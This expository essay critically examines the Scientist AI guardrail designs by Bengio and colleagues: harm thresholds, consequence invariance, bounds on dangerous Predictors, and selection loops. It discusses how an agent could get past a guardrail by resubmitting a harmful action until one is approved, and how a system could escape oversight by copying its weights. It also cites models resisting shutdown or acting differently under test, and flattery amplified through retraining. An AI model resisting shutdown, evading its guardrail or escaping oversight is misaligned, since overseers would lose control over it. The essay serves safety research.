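The guardrail applies its threshold correctly in the first row, even though the results look terrible. Every action it allows has less than a 5% chance of causing harm, given the evidence it has. But a 5% threshold is too high if the harm would be a catastrophe. When the harm would be 1,000 times as large as the action's benefit, the action is worth taking only if the probability of harm is below 0.1%. At that threshold, the average would block every action that is harmful according to even one theory, just as the highest estimate does.

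So the choice between averaging and assuming the worst is partly a choice of threshold. It also depends on how far we trust the weights. If strong evidence has cut a theory's weight to one in 100,000, averaging discounts its predictions of harm accordingly, whereas a shortlist either counts them in full or ignores them. That favors averaging when the weights are right. But if a poor approximation cuts the true theory's weight to a tenth of what it should be, its contribution to the average also falls to a tenth, while the worst-case estimate from the shortlist doesn't change as long as the theory stays on it.

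Assuming the worst is also harder to compute. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the shortlist is much more difficult than approximating the posterior, and that finding a cautious theory requires an optimization each time the guardrail runs. They suggest sampling theories at a low temperature. If theories are scored by posterior probability alone, this can miss a less probable theory that predicts harm, so the score would also have to include the predicted harm.

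### Thresholds in the 2026 design

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues apply the threshold to how much releasing an answer raises the estimated probability of harm. The guardrail estimates this probability with the answer released and with it withheld, converts both estimates to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more.

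This is a relative standard. Suppose the limit is 0.69, a doubling of the odds. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 0.1% increases the log-odds by 2.3, so the guardrail withholds it. An answer that raises the probability from 50% to 60% increases the log-odds by only 0.41, so the guardrail releases it, although it adds about a hundred times as much absolute risk. The rule therefore allows a larger absolute increase in risk when an answer worsens an existing danger than when it creates a new one.

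The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. That assumption is reasonable for a question about making a toxin but not for a question from a doctor in an emergency. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

Many acceptable answers can also add up to an unacceptable risk, as in the bandit game. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of the same harm by 0.1, and the increases added up, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000. The paper therefore sets a second, system-wide limit for the whole series of answers. Meeting the limit for each answer doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to check or assume that the system meets the second limit. One option the paper mentions is a risk budget that each release draws on.

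### Epistemic caution

The 2024 bounds concern the true probability of harm. The 2026 paper has a more modest aim, which is to keep the Predictor from being much more confident than the posterior. For a number ρ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a question if it does either of the following:

- It gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior gives more than ρ (with ρ = 0.1, below 5% when the posterior gives more than 10%).
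- It gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior gives less than 1 − ρ.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of questions on which it fails approaches zero as training continues.

Every failure involves a gap of more than ρ/2 between the Predictor and the posterior. The paper assumes that gaps larger than some margin become vanishingly rare, and that the margin shrinks to zero. Once the margin is below ρ/2, failures must be vanishingly rare too, so the proof's result adds little to the assumption.

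A stricter threshold can compensate for the remaining error, but this works less well for catastrophes, because the acceptable probability of harm is already very low. If that limit is 0.1%, allowing for an error of 0.1 percentage points would lower the threshold to zero, and nothing could be approved. Developers would also have to know the size of the error, and the paper leaves measuring it to future work.

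### Errors on rare questions

The guarantee is also distributional, meaning that it concerns how often the Predictor fails across the questions that come up in use. If the Predictor fails on one question in a million and answers ten million a year, we should expect about ten failures a year, but we can't use the guarantee to predict which questions those will be. Bengio and colleagues compare such failures to those of well-established scientific theories that break down when an experiment reaches untested conditions.

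They reply that these failures become rarer with training and that critical applications can use wide error margins. But a margin based on ordinary questions may be too narrow for questions about an unusual plan to cause harm. An agent may also learn which plans get past the guardrail, and the rare questions would then no longer be rare. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem.

The 2025 paper offers two defenses. The guardrail could use extra computation on a suspicious question, generating explanations that reduce the uncertainty an attacker is trying to exploit. It could also reject any question whose premise is extremely improbable, because small errors in the estimated probabilities can then change the answer greatly. For example, if a premise has a probability of 10^−9, and the probability of the premise and harm together is 5 × 10^−10, the probability of harm given the premise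 is 50%. If the network underestimates the joint probability by only 4 × 10^−10, its answer drops to 10%.

However, almost any detailed premise is improbable. Fifty independent details, each with a probability of one half, have a joint probability of about 10^−15, so a fixed cutoff would reject many ordinary requests. The guardrail would have to distinguish bizarre premises from merely detailed ones.

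### Missing theories and unforeseen harms

Both averaging and assuming the worst fail if the sampler never finds the theory that predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a guardrail might not need complete theories. People often judge a risky decision by telling partial stories about what could go wrong. Bounds based on such stories could remove the need for one theory that correctly describes everything, but Bengio and colleagues haven't yet derived them.

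The true theory may also be missing from the prior. According to the 2024 paper, if the data are independent, the posterior then concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth overall, but such a theory can still be wrong about harm. For example, a model of a power plant that is right about every ordinary day may get more posterior weight than one that is slightly less accurate on ordinary days but predicts meltdowns correctly.

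The posterior can also become confident without good reason. The 2024 paper gives the example of a system that considers only two theories about a fair coin, one that it is biased toward heads and the other that it is equally biased toward tails. If the biases are 60% and 40%, a surplus of ten heads makes the first theory about 58 times as probable as the second. In a long series of tosses, the system becomes nearly certain of one theory, then of the other, and never settles on either.

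Even with a good prior and unlimited computation, the data may contain no sign of a danger. In the 1930s, a careful reasoner would have had little reason to suspect that the new refrigerant gases would damage the ozone layer. Bengio and colleagues reply that when the data leave a harmful mechanism uncertain, the posterior includes that uncertainty and the guardrail can act on it. This helps with dangers that someone can formulate as a plausible hypothesis. The 2026 paper offers no protection against other dangers, because it measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm. A Predictor that matched the posterior perfectly could therefore count as safe and still approve those refrigerants.

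The 2026 safety theorem also doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. For example, it excludes a case where the Predictor outputs 4% instead of 8% on a single question and the guardrail approves an irreversible action as a result.

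## Whether training the sampler can give it goals

A network's accidental errors can cause harm, but they usually won't add up to a plan. A network with a hidden goal would be more dangerous, because it could answer most questions accurately and be wrong only where a wrong answer served the goal. The goal could arise without anyone programming it. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, changes the weights in small steps that lower the loss, and it can settle on any internal process that produces a low loss.

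One such process is an inner optimizer, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes as a system that searches internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside it. This inner objective can differ from the training objective, as long as pursuing it leads to good answers during training. Suppose a Predictor had come to favor answers that keep it in use. Accurate answers would serve that aim during training, so its loss would be low. After deployment, it might underestimate the harm from an action that would make it harder to replace.

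But an inner objective may not lead to coherent scheming. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital system that searches for the surgical plan a trained classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough search, it might produce a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They think it would be much less likely to produce a plan involving blackmail, because the classifier learned from ordinary plans and nothing in them would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

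The worry about inner optimizers takes a particular form with GFlowNets because they resemble reinforcement learning agents. A GFlowNet builds a theory through a series of choices, much as a game-playing program chooses moves, and researchers can train it with reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a GFlowNet as "a stochastic policy or generative model", and "policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for how an agent chooses actions.

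### Choices inside a computation

According to Bengio and colleagues, dangerous agency requires affordances (the actions open to a system), intelligence and goal-directedness. A goal-directed system prefers one state of its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its developers artificially gave one class twice the weight of another. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goal-directedness and few affordances, since it can only output probabilities.

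A system can be goal-directed by this definition even if its choices change nothing in the outside world, as with a chess program that plays against itself inside a computer. A GFlowNet's choices about a causal diagram also change nothing outside the computer. This restriction limits what the system can do, but it might still learn to pursue a goal.

Bengio and colleagues compare Scientist AI to a reinforcement learning agent, which might learn to tamper with its reward even in a simulated environment. They point out that Scientist AI has no explicit reward signal, keeps many hypotheses instead of one policy, and has no lasting memory of interactions with the world. It also answers all kinds of questions, not just those about how to reach a goal.

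The contrast with reinforcement learning is weaker for a GFlowNet, which has a reward and can share its optimum with a reinforcement learning agent. Its choices might even affect its later rewards without contact with the outside world. In the 2025 design, the inference machine learns from theories that the GFlowNet produces, and it may also estimate the likelihoods used in the GFlowNet's reward.

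A loss such as trajectory balance compares each route only with the current reward, so a theory's effect on later rewards does not count in its favor. Training therefore does not directly favor a sampler that manipulates the inference machine, although the two networks could still come to share errors.

### Safeguards in the 2025 design

A system that only answers questions still affects the world through the people who read its answers. Suppose depositors act on an AI's forecast of whether their bank will fail this year. If the AI announces a 2% chance, they leave their money in and the chance is 2%, but if it announces 99%, they withdraw their money and the chance is 99%, so either forecast is correct once the AI has announced it.

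If training rewarded the AI for the accuracy of its published forecasts, it would favor announcing 99% over 2%, because the outcome would be easier to predict after the 99% forecast. The expected log loss would be 0.056 nats instead of 0.098. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that maximizes its long-term accuracy may do so by making the world more predictable.

The main safeguard in the Scientist AI designs is a fixed training objective. The network learns from a static dataset, and nothing that happens after deployment changes its loss. For example, it can lower its loss by modeling bank runs correctly, but not by causing a bank run to make its prediction come true.

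Self-fulfilling forecasts also conflict with the aim that every question have a single correct answer. One way to restore a single answer is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely a bank would be to fail if someone deleted the forecast unread. But the answer may be wrong if people do read it, so a second instance of Scientist AI can check whether releasing it would cause harm.

In the 2026 design, by contrast, the Predictor estimates the probability of failure for each possible announcement, and the scaffold chooses among the announcements that would prove accurate, using criteria that people can audit. The scaffold could choose to announce 2% because a bank failure is harmful.

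Another safeguard is to give the AI no memory between questions, which makes it harder for the AI to learn about its situation or follow a plan. Bengio and colleagues note that a hidden agent might still infer its situation from a question, so they suggest leaving any reference to the AI out of the questions. But a goal stored in the network's weights would not need memory. Every instance has the same weights, so many instances could follow the same policy without communicating.

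Most of these measures limit what a hidden goal could achieve. The fixed objective also affects whether training would favor such a goal, and the 2026 argument relies heavily on it.

### Consequence invariance

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues develop the fixed objective into a requirement called consequence invariance. The training loss, the rule for updating the weights, and the rule for choosing among saved versions must not reward or select a Predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. A developer who deployed ten versions for a month and kept the one with the best forecasting record would break this requirement, even though accuracy was the only criterion. The developer could add that month's events to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

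The requirement covers predicted effects as well as observed ones. In the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explains that if training optimized for accuracy after deployment, a network that could model the effects of its own answers might bias those answers to influence its engineers, for example to obtain more computing power.

Developers can still train the Predictor to answer questions about consequences. The training loss can penalize it for misjudging how likely a bank run is after a given announcement, but not for the bank run itself.

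Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. We can shuffle the possible futures without changing the past or any of the prior probabilities, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. If we shuffle the questions in the same way, the exact posterior gives the same answers as before. A consequence-invariant training process must also treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same way. Rewarding a Predictor for making heads come up would break this symmetry.

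One example is a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line. The Predictor forecasts the probability of a step to the right. If the forecast is between 25% and 75%, the true probability becomes equal to it, so a Predictor could steer the counter toward a chosen position. Reflecting the line around zero leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that forecasts 60% at position 3 must forecast 40% at position −3. To steer toward position 5 from everywhere, it would have to forecast more than 50% at both positions, which the symmetry rules out.

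However, a Predictor that always steers toward zero would pass, because the reflection leaves zero unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they don't analyze. Many real harms may have no suitable counterpart. An engineered pandemic, for instance, has no obvious mirror image that is equally probable.

The requirement also applies to the training process, not to every network it produces. Bengio and colleagues expect that an untrained Predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry because its errors are uneven. Consequence invariance removes a reason for training to favor harmful goals, but a network could still acquire such a goal by accident. The case for safety therefore needs a further argument that such accidents are rare.

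### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if the exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, this further argument is needed because real training stops earlier, at an imperfect Predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that withholds every answer. The definition concerns only behavior, so it applies whether the errors come from an inner optimizer or something else.

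They sort Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same training loss. Theorem 5.26 then states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band at random initialization, before training starts.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within any band.

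This table uses invented figures to show how the bound works.

| Loss band | Dangerous share at initialization | Increase from training | Dangerous share after training | Chance of ending in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.01 per million | 2 times | 0.02 per million | 10% |
| Medium | 1 per million | 10 times | 10 per million | 20% |
| Low | 0.1 per million | 50 times | 5 per million | 70% |

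R_shell is 1 per million, from the medium band, and C_bad is 50, from the low band. The theorem therefore limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor to 50 per million. The actual probability is the average of the shares after training, weighted by the last column:

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 ≈ 5.5 per million

The bound is about nine times too high because it combines the worst figures from different bands.

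The proof is a general version of this calculation. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as "algebraic" once we accept that training can't raise the dangerous share by more than C_bad. They concede that nobody can directly calculate C_bad or R_shell in practice. If C_bad were a million in this example, the bound would be 1 and give no protection. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that both numbers are small.

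The theorem resembles the quantilizer bound, with C_bad in place of 1/q and randomly initialized networks within a loss band as the base distribution. But a quantilizer's cap holds by construction, while C_bad depends on an assumption about how gradient descent behaves.

The base is also less familiar. We know from long experience that most ordinary human actions are fairly harmless, but nobody has comparable experience with randomly initialized networks that happen to predict the world well, because random initialization practically never produces them.

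This makes R_shell especially hard to measure at the low loss a useful Predictor would need. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, perhaps with sampling methods from statistical physics. Such a search would refute a claim that R_shell is small if it found many, but wouldn't confirm the claim if it found none.

### How rare dangerous Predictors are

The argument for a small R_shell concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band made any particular one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

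0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They present this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

If the errors are not independent, the share of Predictors that make all 10,000 could be far larger. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 has failed to learn that small influences add up, so it approves every message in a gradual manipulation. Then at least one in 1,000 Predictors makes all 10,000 errors. This single gap in understanding is enough to coordinate the errors without a hidden goal.

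Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting training from neutral outputs, such as 50% for every question, makes dangerous underestimates less likely, because such an underestimate requires an output well below 50%. That is true of a guardrail with a fixed limit on the probability of harm. But the 2026 guardrail checks how much releasing an answer raises that probability. In the extreme case of an untrained network that outputs 50% for every question, the increase is always zero, so the guardrail releases every answer. Releasing uninformative 50% forecasts would probably do little damage, but a guardrail that used this network to compare an AI agent's actions with inaction would approve every action.

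Bengio and colleagues also make a geometric argument. They treat a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension for each question. If the space has a million dimensions and the harm depends on 100 of them, an arrow pointing in a random direction has, on average, 0.01% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. According to their formula, the chance that this share is at least 1% is no more than about 10^−7,860. Nearly all Predictors with the same total error would therefore make most of their errors on questions unrelated to the harm.

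However, a trained network's errors are unlikely to point in a random direction. If nearly all of them fell on the 1,000 questions that were hardest to learn, and these included the 100 that matter, a typical Predictor would have about 10% of its squared error on those 100. Questions about unprecedented catastrophes may well be among the hardest to learn, because there is so little data about them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalizes.

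Errors on rare questions also have little effect on the loss. If the loss is the average KL divergence from the posterior, reporting 1% when the posterior probability is 18.8% adds 0.39 nats on that question. If questions like this make up one part in 100 million of the training weight, the average loss rises by about 4 billionths of a nat. A Predictor that was wrong on all of them could be in the same band as the most accurate honest Predictors. Bengio and colleagues require training to give questions about harm non-negligible weight, but the few questions on which a plan depends could still get almost none of it.

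### What gradient descent favors

Training might also make dangerous Predictors more common than they were at initialization. Bengio and colleagues compare finding one to finding a needle in a haystack. Training would need some signal of how close it was to a dangerous Predictor, and consequence invariance removes that signal.

Bengio uses Go to illustrate how rare strongly goal-directed systems are. If only one move in 100 is good, and winning takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with a probability of 10^−200. He proposes the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, about 664 bits, as a measure of agency. Systems with higher scores occupy a smaller part of the space of predictors.

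But training can reach a tiny part of the space without rewarding success. A network that learned only to predict strong players' moves would choose good moves far more than 1% of the time, because its data came from people trying to win. Contextualization is supposed to prevent the Predictor from picking up human goals in this way. If it failed, the rarity of goal-directed predictors would offer little protection.

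A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect a hidden goal. In a report on scheming, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a well-behaved AI, because many different goals could motivate a schemer while a well-behaved AI needs fairly specific ones.

Belrose and Pope respond that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalize. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. By a rough calculation, only about one in 10^185,000,000 of the functions that fit those examples would get at least half of the other problems right, yet trained networks do generalize.

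The case for Scientist AI uses the opposite argument, that training will probably miss dangerous Predictors because they are rare. The addition example is a problem for this argument too. Training found an extremely rare kind of function, although the loss contained no information about problems outside the training set. If harmful patterns of error were also easy for networks to learn, their rarity wouldn't stop training from finding them.

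How rare a kind of predictor is also depends on how we choose predictors at random. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a point along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint. A rule such as "underestimate any harm from this company's products" determines the answers to thousands of questions, so predictors that follow it are very rare if we count every possible set of answers, but could be much more common if we count short rules.

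Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining R_shell through an actual sampling process, the random initialization of a network. Initialization may already favor simple functions, which would make generalization less surprising than the count suggests. But their geometric argument starts from a neutral distribution over Predictors, so it needs corrections. The resulting limit on the dangerous share within a band is

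exp(K + K_μ + log N − dΨ)

Here dΨ measures how rare each harmful pattern of errors is under the neutral distribution, and N is the number of such patterns. K_μ corrects for the difference between the neutral distribution and initialization, and K for the effect of training. Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to outweigh the other terms, because it grows with the huge number of possible questions, while the corrections should depend mostly on the few questions that matter to the harm. By the same accounting, K and K_μ together would have to offset a rarity of one in 10^185,000,000 in the addition example, so the corrections can be enormous when networks naturally learn the pattern.

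Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Evolution can find them because natural selection preserves small improvements. This supports Bengio's emphasis on withholding a signal, since rare things are much easier to find when selection favors each step toward them. But selection can also spread a trait it doesn't directly favor, if that trait tends to accompany a useful one. The main uncertainty about C_bad is whether harmful patterns of error tend to accompany something training favors, such as accuracy or simplicity.

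One experiment offers some support for a small C_bad. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit their training data while explicitly rewarding failure on other data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but got less than 53% of the other cases right, where guessing would get 50%. A network trained in the ordinary way got 98.5%. The bad networks' weights were usually close to those of the good ones, yet ordinary training did not produce them.

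This is encouraging because the loss for a Scientist AI would likewise contain no reward for harm. However, a network that fails at random is different from one that fails in a pattern that serves a goal. Researchers have also spent decades developing methods that generalize well, but have much less experience preventing hidden goals.

Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which language models resisted shutdown or behaved differently when they detected a test. These models learned by imitating human text, and developers typically trained them further with human feedback or other rewards. The results are good evidence that goal-directed behavior can appear without anyone intending it, but we can't infer from them whether training toward a posterior would have the same effect.

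Bengio and colleagues suggest a more direct way to look for a large K, which is to compare networks with nearly the same loss. Researchers could choose a stand-in for danger and check whether it correlates with anything the optimizer responds to, such as gradient size or the curvature of the loss. A strong correlation would mean that training could concentrate on the dangerous networks even without a reward for harm.

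### When one error is enough

The rarity argument is much weaker if a single error can cause the harm. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band would make that error, R_shell is at least 1%, compared with 10^−20,000 in the chatbot example. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors. Their examples include an AI system escaping human oversight or helping a single actor accumulate resources or influence.

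However, a plan with many steps may need only one wrong approval to succeed. One way they describe for a system to escape oversight is to copy its weights to an external server. The preparations might be harmless in themselves, so the guardrail could judge them correctly and still fail by approving the final transfer. If the copy then ran without the guardrail, later steps would need no approval.

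The coordination could also come from the agent that the guardrail is supposed to check. Suppose a Predictor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving each harmful proposal. An agent that submitted 500 versions of the same harmful action would have a 99.3% chance of getting at least one approved. The Predictor would not need a goal for this to happen, because the agent would be searching for its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries like these outside the scope of the theorem.

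## Selection among samples as a source of optimization

A selection loop draws many samples, scores them and keeps the best. An agent that resubmits a harmful action until a guardrail approves it is running one. That agent has a goal, but the sampler in a selection loop doesn't need one. If a person or a short program scores the output of a goal-free sampler and keeps the highest-scoring items, the combination optimizes for whatever the score measures. The GFlowNet experiment with peptides included such a step, since the researchers compared only the 100 best of 2,048 sequences.

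### Keeping the best of n

The simplest selection loop is best-of-n sampling, which draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. If each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting some target, the chance that at least one of n independent samples meets it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Draws (n) | Chance of meeting the target | Largest KL divergence from the sampler (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 |
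| 100 | 0.095 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 5.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 7.5 |

To get the last column, let u be the fraction of the sampler's outputs that score lower than a particular output. That output wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n draws. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of this factor over the winning outputs is

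ln n − (n − 1)/n

or about 7.5 nats for 5,000 draws. Ties make the divergence smaller. If the score records only whether a sample meets the target, it is 6.8 nats.

A minor change can also produce a divergence of this size. If a language model made 1,000 independent fifty-fifty word choices and we tilted each to 56:44, the total divergence would be about 7.2 nats, and readers might notice a slight change in style. Best-of-5,000 sampling moves the distribution about as far, but it makes a one-in-1,000 outcome nearly certain. The divergence measures how far the distribution has moved, not whether the movement serves a goal. It also grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so drawing a thousand times as many adds just 6.9 nats.

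Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by at most n, because it can only select from the n outputs the sampler draws. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap. The cap is useful when disastrous plans are rare enough. If the sampler produces one once in a billion draws, best-of-5,000 will select one at most once in 200,000 attempts. But if disastrous plans make up one in 10,000 draws and score higher than all others, best-of-5,000 will select one about 39% of the time.

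Selecting in stages is much more powerful than selecting among complete plans. Suppose a plan has five steps and 1% of the candidates for each step are good. Only one complete plan in ten billion is good throughout. Someone who can score each step separately could draw 500 candidates per step, 2,500 in all, and find a good candidate for every step about 97% of the time.

Optimizing by selecting among samples doesn't require sharpening the sampler or giving it a preference. An accurate posterior sampler may even make selection more effective, because it keeps producing unusual options that a system that relies on one theory would never generate.

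### Asking what an agent would do

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. The user's program would repeatedly query the Scientist AI for what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carry out each answer. If the program also added new observations to each query, the system could become aware of its situation, even though the Scientist AI itself has no memory.

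A user who names a goal in the question supplies the objective and doesn't need to score many samples. Asking for a plan, given that the plan succeeds, produces the same distribution as drawing plans until one succeeds. If one plan in 1,000 would work, adding that condition has the same effect as drawing about 1,000 plans to find one that works.

The 2025 paper treats this as misuse and proposes a second Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would block questions or answers that are too risky. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should also limit users to questions about facts and bar them from asking how agents would behave. Their example of a forbidden question is what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD.

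A user can build an agent out of factual questions. Someone who wants to damage a steel structure could list 1,000 mixtures, ask how likely each is to corrode steel within an hour, and select from the answers. No question mentions an agent or a plan, so a guardrail would have to infer the purpose from the pattern of questions, which could be spread over many accounts. A user with a copy of the system could also remove the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that technical measures can't solve this alone and also call for laws and international treaties.

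### Choosing informative experiments

The 2025 paper includes a selection process of its own. Bengio and colleagues propose training a GFlowNet to suggest experiments that would help scientists decide between competing theories. The more an experiment is expected to reveal about which theory is true, the more likely the GFlowNet would be to suggest it. Humans would then perform or simulate the suggested experiments.

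Calculating the expected information exactly would take a lot of computation, so a separate network learns to estimate it from simulated cases. For each case, the system samples a candidate experiment, a relevant theory from the posterior, and an outcome that the theory predicts. It then divides the outcome's probability under that theory by its average probability over all the theories. The logarithm of this ratio is the network's training target, and the network's estimates become the reward for the experiment generator.

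The objective comes from the designers, and it sounds harmless. But the most informative experiment may also be the most dangerous. In the guardrail example, only theory C predicts that the proposed action will probably do serious harm, so taking the action would be an excellent test of C. With the weights and probabilities from that example, the expected information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the true theory:

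0.483 − 0.110 = 0.373 nats

A safe laboratory test that would come out positive with probability 0.6 under C and 0.3 under A or B has an expected information of only 0.030 nats. A generator that sampled in proportion to expected information would propose the harmful action about twelve times as often as the safe test.

Bengio and colleagues therefore want a guardrail to screen the experiments, and in this case it would block the action. They also worry that a system might tamper with the source of its information. To prevent this, they propose excluding such tampering from the permitted experiments and asking about a hypothetical world that doesn't contain the AI's own computations. Any danger that the guardrail doesn't recognize remains uncontrolled. Experiments are especially likely to raise this problem because they are most useful where the theories are least certain.

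The white paper describes a more passive system. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the Scientist AI doesn't perform experiments, and users have no way to give it a drive to resolve uncertainty. The two accounts are compatible if the experiment generator is a separate component and people decide whether to use it. But the larger system, including those people, would still seek information.

### Proposals and a neutral judge

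The white paper's generator and estimator also form a selection loop if the system keeps only the arguments that the estimator rates highly. The score is meant to measure truth, but it is only the estimator's estimate of what is true. Selection therefore favors both correct arguments and arguments that score well because of the estimator's errors.

Suppose the generator is looking for a proof of a difficult conjecture. One attempt in a million is valid, and the estimator accepts it, but it also wrongly accepts one invalid attempt in 10,000. In a million attempts, the estimator should accept about one valid proof and 100 invalid ones. If the system stops at the first accepted proof, it will be wrong about 99% of the time, even though the estimator classifies 99.99% of attempts correctly.

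Averaging is much less sensitive to such errors. If the system averaged the probabilities from many sampled explanations, as in the 2026 pipeline, one bad explanation in 10,000 would have little effect. The problem becomes serious when the system keeps only the most convincing explanation, or when the generator learns from the estimator's ratings. Fornasiere and colleagues note that similar pairs of components already improve machine learning systems, including actor–critic methods in reinforcement learning, in which an actor learns to take actions that a critic rates highly. A generator trained this way could become good at finding explanations that the estimator wrongly rates highly, without intending to deceive.

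In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer that a misleading explanation should be hard to construct. If a chain of plausible steps doesn't support its conclusion, the Predictor's probabilities should be inconsistent with each other, which training penalizes. This penalty would help against arguments with a faulty step, but less against a false premise to which the Predictor consistently assigns a high probability.

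The 2026 paper allows the scaffold to select among candidate outputs if it uses explicit criteria that people have audited. Acceptable criteria include calibration on the training data, results on a fixed set of tests, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Even if an audit establishes that the scaffold selects for what its designers intended, the highest-scoring candidate may not be good, because the score may be wrong.

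### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast can change the event it describes, and then the scaffold may have to choose which accurate forecast to release. The 2026 paper defines a consistent forecast q for an answer y to a question x by the condition

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Q is the Predictor's estimate and Q̃ is the forecast the scaffold releases. The "do" expression means that we suppose the scaffold releases q, regardless of why. A forecast is consistent if the Predictor would still give the same probability after accounting for the effects of releasing it. Researchers call such a forecast a performative fixed point.

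In the earlier example of a bank run, forecasts of 2% and 99% were both consistent. Now suppose that the bank has a 2% chance of failing after any forecast up to 20% and a 99% chance after any forecast of 60% or more, and that the chance rises in a straight line between those two forecasts. The consistent forecasts are then 2%, 33% and 99%.

Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm, here 2%. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a different rule, which ignores consequences and picks the forecast that "commits the least about the future". This keeps preferences out of the choice, but the chosen forecast can still cause harm. If the rule means picking the forecast closest to 50%, the scaffold would announce 33%, and the bank would be about sixteen times as likely to fail as after a forecast of 2%.

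Choosing the safest forecast is optimization, since the scaffold selects one future over another and acts to bring it about. The 2026 design permits this because people can inspect the scaffold's criteria. The scaffold could still have considerable power. If 20 forecasts each had two consistent values, it would choose among more than a million combinations. When the forecasts concern elections or financial markets, people will disagree about which combination is best, and inspecting the criteria may not settle the disagreement.

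Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose the government rescues the bank whenever the forecast chance of failure is above 50%. The true chance is 10% with a rescue and 80% without one. A forecast of 80% would prompt a rescue and so be too high, while a forecast of 10% would be too low. Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest inconsistency. Here that is 50%, which is still 30 percentage points below the true chance, so withholding the forecast might be better.

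### Training on what users liked

The loops described so far leave the Predictor's weights unchanged. If developers retrain a model on the outputs people chose, its later samples will reflect that selection even when nobody scores those samples.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering. Users approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 40% of the others, and developers train the next version to imitate the approved answers. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5. After one round, about 14% of answers are flattering. After ten rounds, about 87% are, even though no user asked for a flattering model and each round changed it only moderately.

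Consequence invariance requires developers to choose among the Predictor's checkpoints, or saved versions of the network, by measurements on the fixed training data, not by users' reactions to its answers. Developers can still record those reactions as facts in a later dataset, so that a new Predictor learns which answers people like without being rewarded for giving them.

But the rule covers only the training process, and selection can continue outside it. If a company abandons a candid system because customers prefer a flattering competitor, customers' choices have selected for flattery, even though neither developer used customer reactions in training. Engineers might also remember which design choices led to popular products and repeat them in the next system. Writing a requirement that excluded every such influence would be hard, and checking compliance would be harder.

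### Why tools become agents

The same commercial pressure may lead people to turn predictors into agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI systems that only advise people will lose out to systems that act, for two reasons. A person who has to read and approve every recommendation adds cost and delay, so a competitor who removes that person gains an advantage. Agents can also learn which data to collect and which computations to run, which can make them better at thinking as well as acting.

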